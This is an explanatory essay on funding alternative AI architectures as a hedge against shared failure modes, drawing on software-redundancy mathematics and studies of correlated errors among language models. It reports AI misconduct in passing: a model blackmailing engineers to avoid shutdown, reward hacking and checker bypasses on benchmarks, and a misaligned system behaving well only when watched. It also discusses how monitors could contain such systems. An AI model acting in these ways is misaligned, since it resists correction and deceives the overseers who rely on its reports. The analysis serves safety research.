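# Funding alternative AI architectures and paradigms as a hedge against shared failure modes

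## What is the hedge, and what is it meant to protect against?

A hedge is an investment that pays off when the main bet fails. In artificial intelligence, the main bet is a single way of building systems. The companies with the most capable models compete with each other, but they build their models in much the same way, and none of them can guarantee what goals a finished model will have. A flaw in the shared method could therefore appear in all their models at once. Some governments and foundations fund systems built in other ways. This funding is a hedge only if those systems would keep working when the usual ones failed.

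### How developers make a leading model

Training starts with a neural network, which is a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are adjustable numbers called weights. A training program shows the network examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to make such mistakes rarer, without anyone writing rules into the network.

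The architecture is the plan for how those units pass information to one another. Most state-of-the-art general-purpose models use an architecture called the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. A transformer cuts text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and relates them through a mechanism called attention. Raschka explains in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs* that attention weights the other tokens visible to each token by importance and uses the result to build a representation of that token in context. The representation of "bank" can therefore differ after "river" and after "savings".

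Developers then pretrain the network. They collect and filter a huge amount of text from the internet and train the network to predict the next token, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal and can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

Post-training shapes how the model behaves, partly through imitation of good examples and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check. Developers then turn the model into an agent by adding software that lets it use tools and work through many steps with little supervision. According to the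 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains in capability came mostly from making models larger, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. The stage at which graders shape behaviour therefore matters more than it used to.

### Four layers of difference

Calling an AI system "different" is vague unless we specify which of four layers differ: the architecture, the data, the training objective (what training rewards), and the form of use, such as a chatbot, an agent or a component supervised by other software. Together, these layers make up a paradigm, the whole method of building an AI system.

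A second company's transformer doesn't differ deeply from the first company's at any of these layers. Its engineers choose their own filters and graders, but they draw on the same internet. Some companies even train on a rival's outputs, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Qwen and Llama models, as *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes, and people have further trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

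State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, change the architecture. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, but the computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model processes text in order and compresses it into a memory of fixed size. This takes much less computation for long texts, but pure versions can struggle to copy or look up exact details, and The Sequence's *Beyond Transformer* reports that the strongest results come from hybrids that keep a few attention layers. A developer can still pretrain such a model on the usual text and then apply the usual reinforcement learning.

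Diffusion language models do roughly the reverse, keeping the transformer but changing the training objective. The model learns to restore tokens hidden at random, so it can later fill in many words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes one of them, LLaDA, which uses the architecture of Meta's Llama 3 without the restriction on looking at later tokens.

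A neurosymbolic system combines a trained neural network with explicit rules, logic or a proof checker. How far it departs from current systems depends on how tightly these parts are integrated. If an ordinary language model proposes a plan and a separate program checks it, only the way the model is used has changed. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) calls this the "tack-on" approach. Its *CLARA* programme aims to combine learning and automated reasoning at a much finer grain, which would change the architecture itself.

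The last example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", is a non-agentic predictor, meaning it would explain and forecast but take no actions of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a world model that generates theories to explain data and a second component that uses those theories to answer questions, both with an explicit measure of uncertainty. The proposal changes the system's objective and how it is used, but it could in principle run on many architectures.

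| System, compared with a leading model | Architecture | Data | Training objective | Form of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second company's transformer | Same | Mostly the same | Same | Same |
| State-space model | Different | Can be the same | Can be the same | Same |
| Diffusion language model | Nearly the same | Can be the same | Different | Same |
| Neurosymbolic system | Different only if tightly combined | Can be the same | Can be the same | Different |
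| Non-agentic predictor | Left open | Left open | Different | Different |

None of the five is defined by its training data, though some other systems are. For example, one team in a German competition for new approaches is training a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of text or images.

The table matters because a flaw that enters at one layer may survive a change at another. For example, replacing attention with a more efficient mechanism will not remove a flaw that comes from the reward. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues from earlier studies that neither company names nor architecture names are a good guide to whether two models fail independently.

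### Misalignment and shared failure

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, Anthropic found in tests that its Claude model would in some scenarios try to blackmail the engineers overseeing it to avoid a shutdown (Fortune, 2026). Getting a date wrong is a mistake, not a sign of misalignment. The distinction matters because the safety case for a hedge rests mainly on wrong aims, which are harder to count than wrong answers.

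A shared failure mode is a way of failing that several systems have in common because of how their developers built them. It can cause correlated failure, which means the systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose two models each fail on 10 tasks in 100. If their failures are independent, both should fail on the same task about once in 100. If both fail on the same task six times in 100, the failures are correlated, and anyone who uses one model to catch the other's errors has less protection than they would expect from the individual error rates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) considers failures that are wrong answers and asks whether models agree with each other more than they agree with the truth.

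Economists and computer scientists call the general problem algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised it in 2021, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts. They showed that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone adopts it, because they all then make the same mistakes. Less accurate judges can do better as a group if their errors are independent.

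Reinforcement learning could give every developer's model the same flaw, because all the leading developers train against graders that score a model's output, and no grader is perfect. For example, a developer may want a model that writes correct programs. Correctness is hard to score directly, so the grader runs a set of tests and rewards the model when they pass. A correct program passes, but so does one that detects the tests and returns the expected answers, and training strengthens whichever behaviour earned the reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines this problem, called reward hacking, as improving a measured objective by exploiting its gaps instead of achieving the intended outcome. The larger worry is that a model might generalise from many such episodes and adopt a lasting aim of pleasing the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls such a model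 a reward-seeker, meaning that it optimises for what it believes the grader rewards.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning increases reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents tasks with tools and available shortcuts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by tuning DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning, had the highest exploit rate at 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. This comparison covers one model family on one benchmark, so it is only suggestive. Two Claude models scored 0% on the same test. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found a similar spread on very long software tasks. GPT-5.5 submitted work with a clear bypass of the checker in 26% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, although the benchmark's defences caught every bypass.

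So the common method makes the flaw possible, and some of each developer's own choices strongly affect how often it appears. A score of 0% is less reassuring than it looks, because a reward-seeker that expected its graders to catch and punish cheating would also behave perfectly in the test.

To tell whether models fail together, we need to know which tasks they fail on as well as how often they fail. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined records of agents that were trying to raise scores on various benchmarks, and found that whether they cheated depended largely on the task. None cheated on a set of competition mathematics problems. On a benchmark called BFCL, the paper's automatic check flagged most runs, and auditors agreed with most of the flags. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, models from two different Chinese companies, cheated in nearly the same way. In 22 of their 24 instances, they wrote training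 data from the test items they had failed. The GPT models cheated rarely, mostly by rerunning one recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best score. The counts are small, but a shared failure mode would produce this kind of clustering on the same tasks. All these agents were built with the same broad method, so the comparison cannot show whether a different kind of system would also have cheated.

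### Two policies

A funder worried about shared failure modes can pay either for more developers of the same kind of system (developer diversity) or for different kinds of system (paradigm diversity).

Developer diversity is the more familiar policy. In September 2025, Canada's public development bank and an investment firm committed $100 million to Cohere, a Canadian maker of language models, as part of a $500 million funding round described in Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). Such investments have commercial aims, but they also offer some protection against one company's failings, such as a badly designed grader, poor security or bankruptcy. The spread in cheating rates suggests that companies do differ in these ways. But funding more developers does not protect against a flaw inherent in a method they all use.

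Paradigm diversity is meant to protect against that flaw, and a system from another paradigm could help in two ways. It could replace the usual systems if they proved impossible to align, or it could act as a check on them while they remain in use. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio proposes that non-agentic systems could monitor untrusted agents and reject dangerous inputs or outputs. Few people would switch to a replacement that couldn't do most of what the original did. A check can be less capable, as long as it detects the problems that matter and doesn't share the blind spot of the systems it monitors.

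Funding novel architectures competes for money and talent with funding another conventional developer. A novel system is the better hedge only if funding it reduces the chance that all AI systems are misaligned at once by more than spending the same money on another conventional developer would, so showing that it fails differently from GPT or Claude is not enough.

### Who pays, and why

Discussions of the subject often mention four public efforts. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million behind *Safeguarded AI*, which once planned to fund specialised AI systems but now concentrates on tools for formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, is running a €125 million contest in which ten European teams can each win up to €26.5 million, as SPRIND (2026)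 announced in July. Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, and LawZero (2026) says the money will go towards a "fundamentally new form" of advanced AI. DARPA opened its call for CLARA in February 2026, but the programme's page gives no total funding figure.

Philanthropic sums are smaller. LawZero had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025, including a grant from Bill Gates's family fund (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing one leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up, raised $1.1 billion in a single early round, more than the British, German and Canadian-German commitments combined. SPRIND plans to help three winners raise a billion euros each afterwards,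 which suggests how much it thinks a serious contender needs.

The people who call this spending a "hedge" are mostly outsiders. Bengio's proposal comes closest to one, since it offers a guardrail against agents that others may build despite the risks. ARIA's stated aim is also safety, but in the narrower sense of assurance, meaning evidence that AI-produced code and control systems will behave as specified. DARPA wants assurance too, for medicine, finance and military uses that include command and control and the "kill web", the network that links sensors to weapons. Its complaint is that nobody can verify today's systems well enough, which would be a problem even if every company's model failed in a different way.

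Germany's contest has a different purpose. SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) sets the goal of creating at least three European frontier labs, and rules out incremental improvements to existing architectures because a latecomer who copies the leaders stays behind them. A single grant can also have mixed motives. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation in an agreement mainly about sovereign capacity and reducing dependence on foreign technology.

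A funder's motive matters because different motives can lead to different choices of projects. To enter the German contest, a team had to promise at least a tenfold improvement on some essential measure, such as data efficiency, energy consumption or the ability to learn continuously. A system could meet that standard and still, like other systems, learn to produce whatever its grader scores highly.

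## When does diversity lower the risk, and when does it raise it?

The case for funding different kinds of AI depends on the claim that systems built in different ways are less likely to fail together. Engineers relied on the same idea decades ago when they built ordinary software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Their mathematics makes the claim precise and helps explain why some people who fear an AI catastrophe would prefer less diversity.

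The engineers' method was N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, all the versions run at once, and the majority's output is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978 and cites cost as a major obstacle, since N versions cost around N times as much as one. Now that AI has made code cheap to write, people have started experimenting with the method again.

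The method is attractive because two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together only about once in a million runs if their failures were independent. Its advocates largely took that independence for granted.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that the screening would not weed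 out the faults they had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 tests on which two or more failed. There were actually 1,255 such tests, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. A shared teacher could not explain the pattern, because programs from the two universities often failed on the same tests.

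The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson estimated that about half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. The specification had already been debugged in an earlier experiment, and they did not blame it. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others, and people working separately made mistakes on the same parts.

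The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students called the programming process casual and the 200 entrance tests inadequate. In their own experiment, six teams wrote in six programming languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, whereas independence depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and the group had published no figures on that. In Knight and Leveson's data, many of the joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs.

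Knight and Leveson had the stronger case. A NASA-led team that included one of their critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs that four universities had developed using a method close to the one UCLA favoured. The team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The point about unrelated faults also matters for AI because it means two systems can look very different inside and still fail on the same cases.

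Redundancy still helped a great deal, however, so the result was narrower than many readers took it to be. The average program failed on 0.07% of tests, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on 0.004%. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*).

### Why separate teams fail together

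Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this should happen. They imagined the population of programs that teams might write to a given specification. For each case x that a program might face, θ(x) is the share of those programs that would fail on it, and therefore the chance that a newly developed program fails on x. A hard case is one with a high θ.

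Suppose two teams work in complete isolation. On any given case, the chance that both of their programs fail is θ(x) multiplied by itself, just as independence requires. But nobody knows which case will come next, so what matters to a user is the average over all cases:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over cases, weighted by how often each one arises, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from case to case. The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two programs' failure rates. Since a variance is never negative, two isolated teams using the same method can't get a joint failure rate below that product, and they match it only if every case is equally hard. One program's failure is evidence that the case is hard, which raises the odds that the other program has failed too.

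Assuming that programs fail independently can greatly overstate the benefit of diversity. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of cases. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of cases, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, so adding a second team's program removes about a third of the failures instead of nearly all of them. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a milder case, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A designer who assumed independence would order five versions to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but seventeen are needed.

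A second AI developer using the usual paradigm is much like a second isolated team. It provides some protection, but its engineers face the same difficulties, including imperfect graders, and the variance term limits how much protection another developer can add.

### What a second method changes

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that work by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, because a case that is hard for one may be easy for the other. The chance that both systems fail becomes:

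P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both methods and negative when different cases tend to be hard for each. The mathematical case for paradigm diversity is that a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

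Suppose there are two kinds of case, equally common. Method A fails on 20% of the first kind and never on the second. Method B fails on 10% of each kind. Method C never fails on the first kind and fails on 20% of the second. All three fail 10% of the time overall, so they would tie in a ranking by failure rate.

Two A systems can fail together only on the first kind of case, where they do so with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. That kind comes up half the time, which makes 2% overall. The same arithmetic gives the other pairs:

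| Pair of systems | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| A and another A | 2% | 18% |
| A and B | 1% | 19% |
| A and C | 0% | 20% |

If a funder adds a new system to an existing A system, the chance that both will fail on a case depends only on how often the new one fails where A fails. In those cases, a second A system fails 20% of the time, B fails 10% of the time, and C never fails.

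Using a different method is therefore not enough to lower the risk. For example, a method D might fail on 25% of the first kind of case and 60% of the second. Most of its failures fall where A has none, so A and D look like an excellent match, but they fail together 2.5% of the time, more often than two A systems do. Littlewood and colleagues warn more generally that a much weaker second method can cancel the gain from diversity. But two mediocre methods that fail on very different cases can also make a better pair than the two best methods.

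Keeping development teams apart to make their systems diverse can also let errors through. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separating the teams would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements. AI developers face a similar tradeoff when deciding whether to share safety findings, since sharing may make each system safer but also make the systems more alike.

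Mixing two methods usually helps, even when they share many weaknesses. If two A systems would both fail as often as two B systems would, then one of each will both fail no more often, and less often unless each case is equally hard for both methods. This follows because the average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, where θA and θB are the probabilities that an A system and a B system fail on a given case. Littlewood and Miller also showed that, other things being equal, a funder who can afford five systems, knows three methods and needs only one system to work should spread the systems across the methods as evenly as possible, as AABBC rather than AAABC.

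Two systems can fail together less often than independent systems would if the correlation between the methods used to build them is negative. When Littlewood and Miller calculated this correlation from real data, it was positive for the Knight and Leveson programs and negative only for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues are also wary of systems that differ in their basic principles of operation, such as two aircraft instruments that measure speed by different physics. This difference protects against a broken sensor, but the people who program the two instruments can still make the same mistake. A new AI architecture trained against the usual graders would have much the same weakness.

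### If one failure is enough

The right-hand column of the table is awkward for supporters of diversity. For any two systems, the chance that both fail plus the chance that at least one fails equals the sum of their individual failure rates, here 20%. If those rates stay fixed, any reduction diversity makes in the chance that both fail raises the chance that at least one fails by the same amount.

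Some people worried about extinction from AI have concluded that we are lucky the leading labs all build AI in the same way. If a single sufficiently dangerous system can destroy us, labs taking different approaches create more separate chances of disaster. Suppose each of four labs has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned system. If their outcomes are fully correlated, either all four systems are misaligned or none is, so the chance of at least one misaligned system is 10%. If their outcomes are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

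The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a catastrophe:

| Misaligned systems needed, out of four | Risk if fully correlated | Risk if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 34% |
| Two | 10% | 5% |
| Three | 10% | 0.4% |
| Four | 10% | 0.01% |

So the argument for sameness fails if three aligned systems can reliably contain one misaligned one, but they would have to be fairly reliable. Under the pessimistic assumption that two misaligned systems always cause a catastrophe, independence is safer than full correlation only if the three aligned systems would contain the misaligned one at least 84% of the time.

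A funder decides whether to add a system to an existing field. Suppose the mainstream labs' systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, with a 10% chance of misalignment, and a grant adds one system from another paradigm with an independent 10% chance. The chance that every system is misaligned falls from 10% to 1%, while the chance that at least one is misaligned rises from 10% to 19%. Whether the grant lowers the overall risk depends on two probabilities: that an aligned new system would contain misaligned mainstream systems, and that aligned mainstream systems would contain a misaligned new one. With these numbers, the grant lowers the risk if the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

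Stronger aligned systems could probably contain a small misaligned newcomer easily, so a newcomer needs only a modest chance of helping in the opposite case, where it is aligned and the mainstream is not, to lower the overall risk. But a weak system may have almost no chance against a misaligned mainstream, and then it only adds a little risk. Containment also depends on the kind of attack. Defenders can often repair a computer network after a break-in, but they could not recall an engineered virus once someone had released it.

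### The argument for an ecosystem

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), at King's College London and elsewhere, make the opposite case in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. Drawing on results by Gödel and Turing on the limits of proof and computation, they argue that nobody can fully predict or control an AI system general enough to count as human-level, so guaranteed alignment is impossible. They favor having many systems with different goals, none of them dominant, that compete and check each other's extremes. They say the chance that all the systems turn harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows.

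That claim belongs in the bottom row of the table above, where all four systems must fail. It also depends almost entirely on the assumption that the agents have "orthogonal objectives", meaning roughly that their goals are unrelated. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that separate development isn't enough to make failures independent, and the paper gives no other reason to expect AI systems' goals to be unrelated. The proof about prediction doesn't help either, because we can't infer from the lack of a guarantee whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%.

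The group also ran an experiment, prompting models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama and Grok to play different roles. Some put human welfare first, some put the environment first, and some pursued arbitrary goals. The models then debated questions such as how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation", while a human or a deliberately subversive AI model tried to change their minds. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions, but the same rigidity made them harder to correct once they had gone wrong. Open models were easier to influence and expressed a wider range of views, which the university presents as a source of resilience.

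A model's openness to persuasion by its peers could equally be a weakness, because bad peers can persuade it too. The experiment also provides little evidence about containment. The participants were all language models from the usual paradigm, and most of the variety came from their instructions. The researchers measured how opinions shifted in a debate, not whether one system can stop another from doing harm.

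Neither camp has settled how many aligned systems it takes to contain a misaligned one. The people who favour sameness assume that no number is enough, while the King's group assumes that a varied population will contain it.

### Competitors and checks

Whether diversity lowers or raises the risk depends partly on design. In the nuclear protection systems that Littlewood and colleagues describe, two separate channels monitor the reactor and either can shut it down on its own, so an emergency is missed only if both fail.

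An AI system from a different paradigm could play a similar part. Suppose it reviews a mainstream agent's proposed actions and can block dangerous ones, as Bengio suggests for his non-agentic systems. A harmful action then goes through only if the agent proposes it and the reviewer misses it, so the relevant risk is the chance that both fail, which diversity lowers. If developers instead deploy the same system as another powerful agent, it could cause harm itself, and the "at least one" column applies. Diversity is therefore much easier to defend when the new system checks other systems than when it competes with them.

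A veto also makes needless shutdowns more likely, because a mistake by any one channel is enough to cause one. Two reviewers with different blind spots will miss fewer dangers between them, but if they also raise false alarms on different cases, they will block more harmless work. Operators who lose patience with false alarms may switch a reviewer off.

Majority voting gives weaker protection than a veto, and diversity can make it fail more often. Suppose three rare kinds of case each make up 1% of the total. System A always fails on the first and second kinds, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each system alone fails on 2% of cases, and so would a vote among three copies of A. But a vote among A, B and C fails on all three kinds, or 3% of cases, because two of the three systems fail on each kind.

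Adding voters also makes a majority vote less reliable when most of the possible voters are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee considered cases on which 60% of possible programs would fail. In such cases, a single program is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three about 65% and a majority of five about 68%. If the usual training method produced misaligned systems more often than not, a majority vote among such systems would be less trustworthy than a single system.

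### When the failure is a lasting aim

This mathematics comes from the study of programs that give wrong outputs, while the hedge is mainly about systems with wrong aims. The two problems are less different than they may seem, because software faults, like wrong aims, persist. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, a program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault, and chance plays a part only because nobody knows which inputs will arrive.

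But Eckhardt and Lee assume a steady stream of inputs that arrive at random. A reactor can't time its overheating to exploit a weakness in its protection software, while a misaligned AI system might well behave properly whenever it expected a check and act only when it expected to succeed. It could also try again. If a reviewer catches 99% of harmful attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 63%. A reviewer that is good enough for occasional mistakes may not be good enough against a system that keeps trying, unless people shut the system down after catching its first attempt.

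The formulas also work if x is an unknown fact about how AI training works, such as whether imperfect graders tend to produce reward-seekers, and θ(x) is the chance that a newly trained system is misaligned if that fact holds. The two kinds of case in the earlier example then become two theories that we find equally plausible. If two developers use method A, the chance that both their systems are misaligned is still 2%, and using method C still reduces the joint risk to zero.

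The 2% is now an average over two theories, though, rather than the frequency of something that happens on one occasion in 50. One of the theories is already true, and if it is the bad one, every developer who uses method A faces a 20% risk. In the extreme case, where the bad theory makes misalignment certain under method A, extra developers using that method give no protection, and only another method can help.

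Measuring θ in this sense is close to impossible. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that testers need about 4,600 consecutive failure-free demands to be 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high. Knight and Leveson had 27 programs and a million tests, whereas with AI there are only a few paradigms to compare and only one value of x.

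Any estimate of the covariance between two paradigms is therefore a judgement about whether the cause that would give one system the wrong aims is also present in the other. The closest thing to a measurement comes from ordinary wrong answers, which researchers can count.

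## Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. When two of them get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer much more often than two random guessers would. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from how developers build the models and how much comes from the questions. This matters to funders because a new paradigm could remove only the overlap that comes from how models are built.

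### Two leaderboards

The largest count comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, in which Elliot Kim and three co-authors used models' existing answers from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, covers open models, which anyone can download. The other, Stanford University's HELM, also covers closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

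| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | Usually 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 42% | 60% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than random guessers would. In one unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Knowing which company released a model may therefore not be enough to know where it came from.

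The team then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to a pair's agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer adds 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture adds 7.6. When both models in an otherwise average pair get a question wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they share both features and about 40% of the time if they share neither, which is still three times the rate for random guessing.

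On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That rate rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate, whereas having the same developer adds only 2.2 percentage points.

In this study, "architecture" means the software class that Hugging Face lists for each model, such as Llama, Qwen2 or Gemma2, all of which are transformers. Falcon3-10B, from the United Arab Emirates, counts as a Llama. One of the 349 models, Falcon3-Mamba-7B, is a state-space model, so only 348 of the 60,726 pairs compare a state-space model with a transformer. Many of the other models are versions of Qwen or Llama that outsiders have retrained or merged, so two models with the same architecture often descend from the same parent. The 7.6 points therefore mostly measure similarity between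 related transformers, and are almost no evidence of what would happen if a developer abandoned the transformer.

Shared errors can have large effects even when everyone uses a different model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers' rankings were independent, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case every employer was right to reject them.

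### Better models are more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. The measure starts from the agreement above that level and divides it by the most there could be:

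similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and a score of one means they always agree. The full version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. Across more than 100 open models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models were more similar to models of about the same ability from other developers.

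This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one company's model to check another's. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 41% compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B.

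But a much weaker model can cancel the gain from diversity, so more similar models do not always fail together more often. In the hiring simulation, employers got the best applicants when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. A funder who pays for a weak but unusual system may be giving up accuracy to get less correlated errors.

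### The value of another model

Correlated mistakes also limit what a funder can gain by adding developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, whose combined votes carried only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

A standard formula shows why the benefit levels off. If the errors of each pair of judges have correlation ρ, a panel of n judges is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ at 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 votes, and no number of judges can exceed 1/ρ, or 2.5. Adding similar judges moves the panel closer to that limit, which rises only if the judges' errors are less correlated.

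Some pairs of models fail together less often than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Ross Tieman and Evan Markou of the Australian National University looked for a way to identify these pairs in advance. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, and ran the answers through a file-compression program.

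A compression program shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If two answers, x and y, have patterns in common, the program can use what it found in x to shorten y, so the two together take up little more space than one alone. If C is the length after compression, the distance between the answers is:

distance = (C(x and y joined) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

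The distance is near zero for almost identical texts and near one for texts with little in common. It also picks up superficial differences, such as how often a model uses certain characters. To remove these, Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters in each answer and measured the distances again. They kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled text could not predict. Their finding depends on this step, because without it, pairs that were further apart had slightly more correlated failures.

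The researchers then compared all 703 pairs on ten separate benchmarks, counting how often both models gave the same wrong answer and correcting for chance. The corrected score fell 48%, from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not help predict the score, which was 0.141 and 0.139 at the two ends of that range.

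Greater distance still went with less shared failure on all ten benchmarks after Tieman and Markou allowed for accuracy and meaning, but the relationship was modest. The average rank correlation was −0.216, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

Today's models have some real diversity, so a buyer could choose a less correlated pair without waiting for a new paradigm. But even the most different pairs shared more failures than the chance correction predicted. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of models chosen this way would be more reliable, and a distance between outputs cannot show whether the data, the architecture or the post-training caused the difference.

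### Independent compared with what?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports some of the highest correlations between models' errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, whose outcomes were already known. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as one and "no" as zero. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with theirs at 0.75 and 0.74. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

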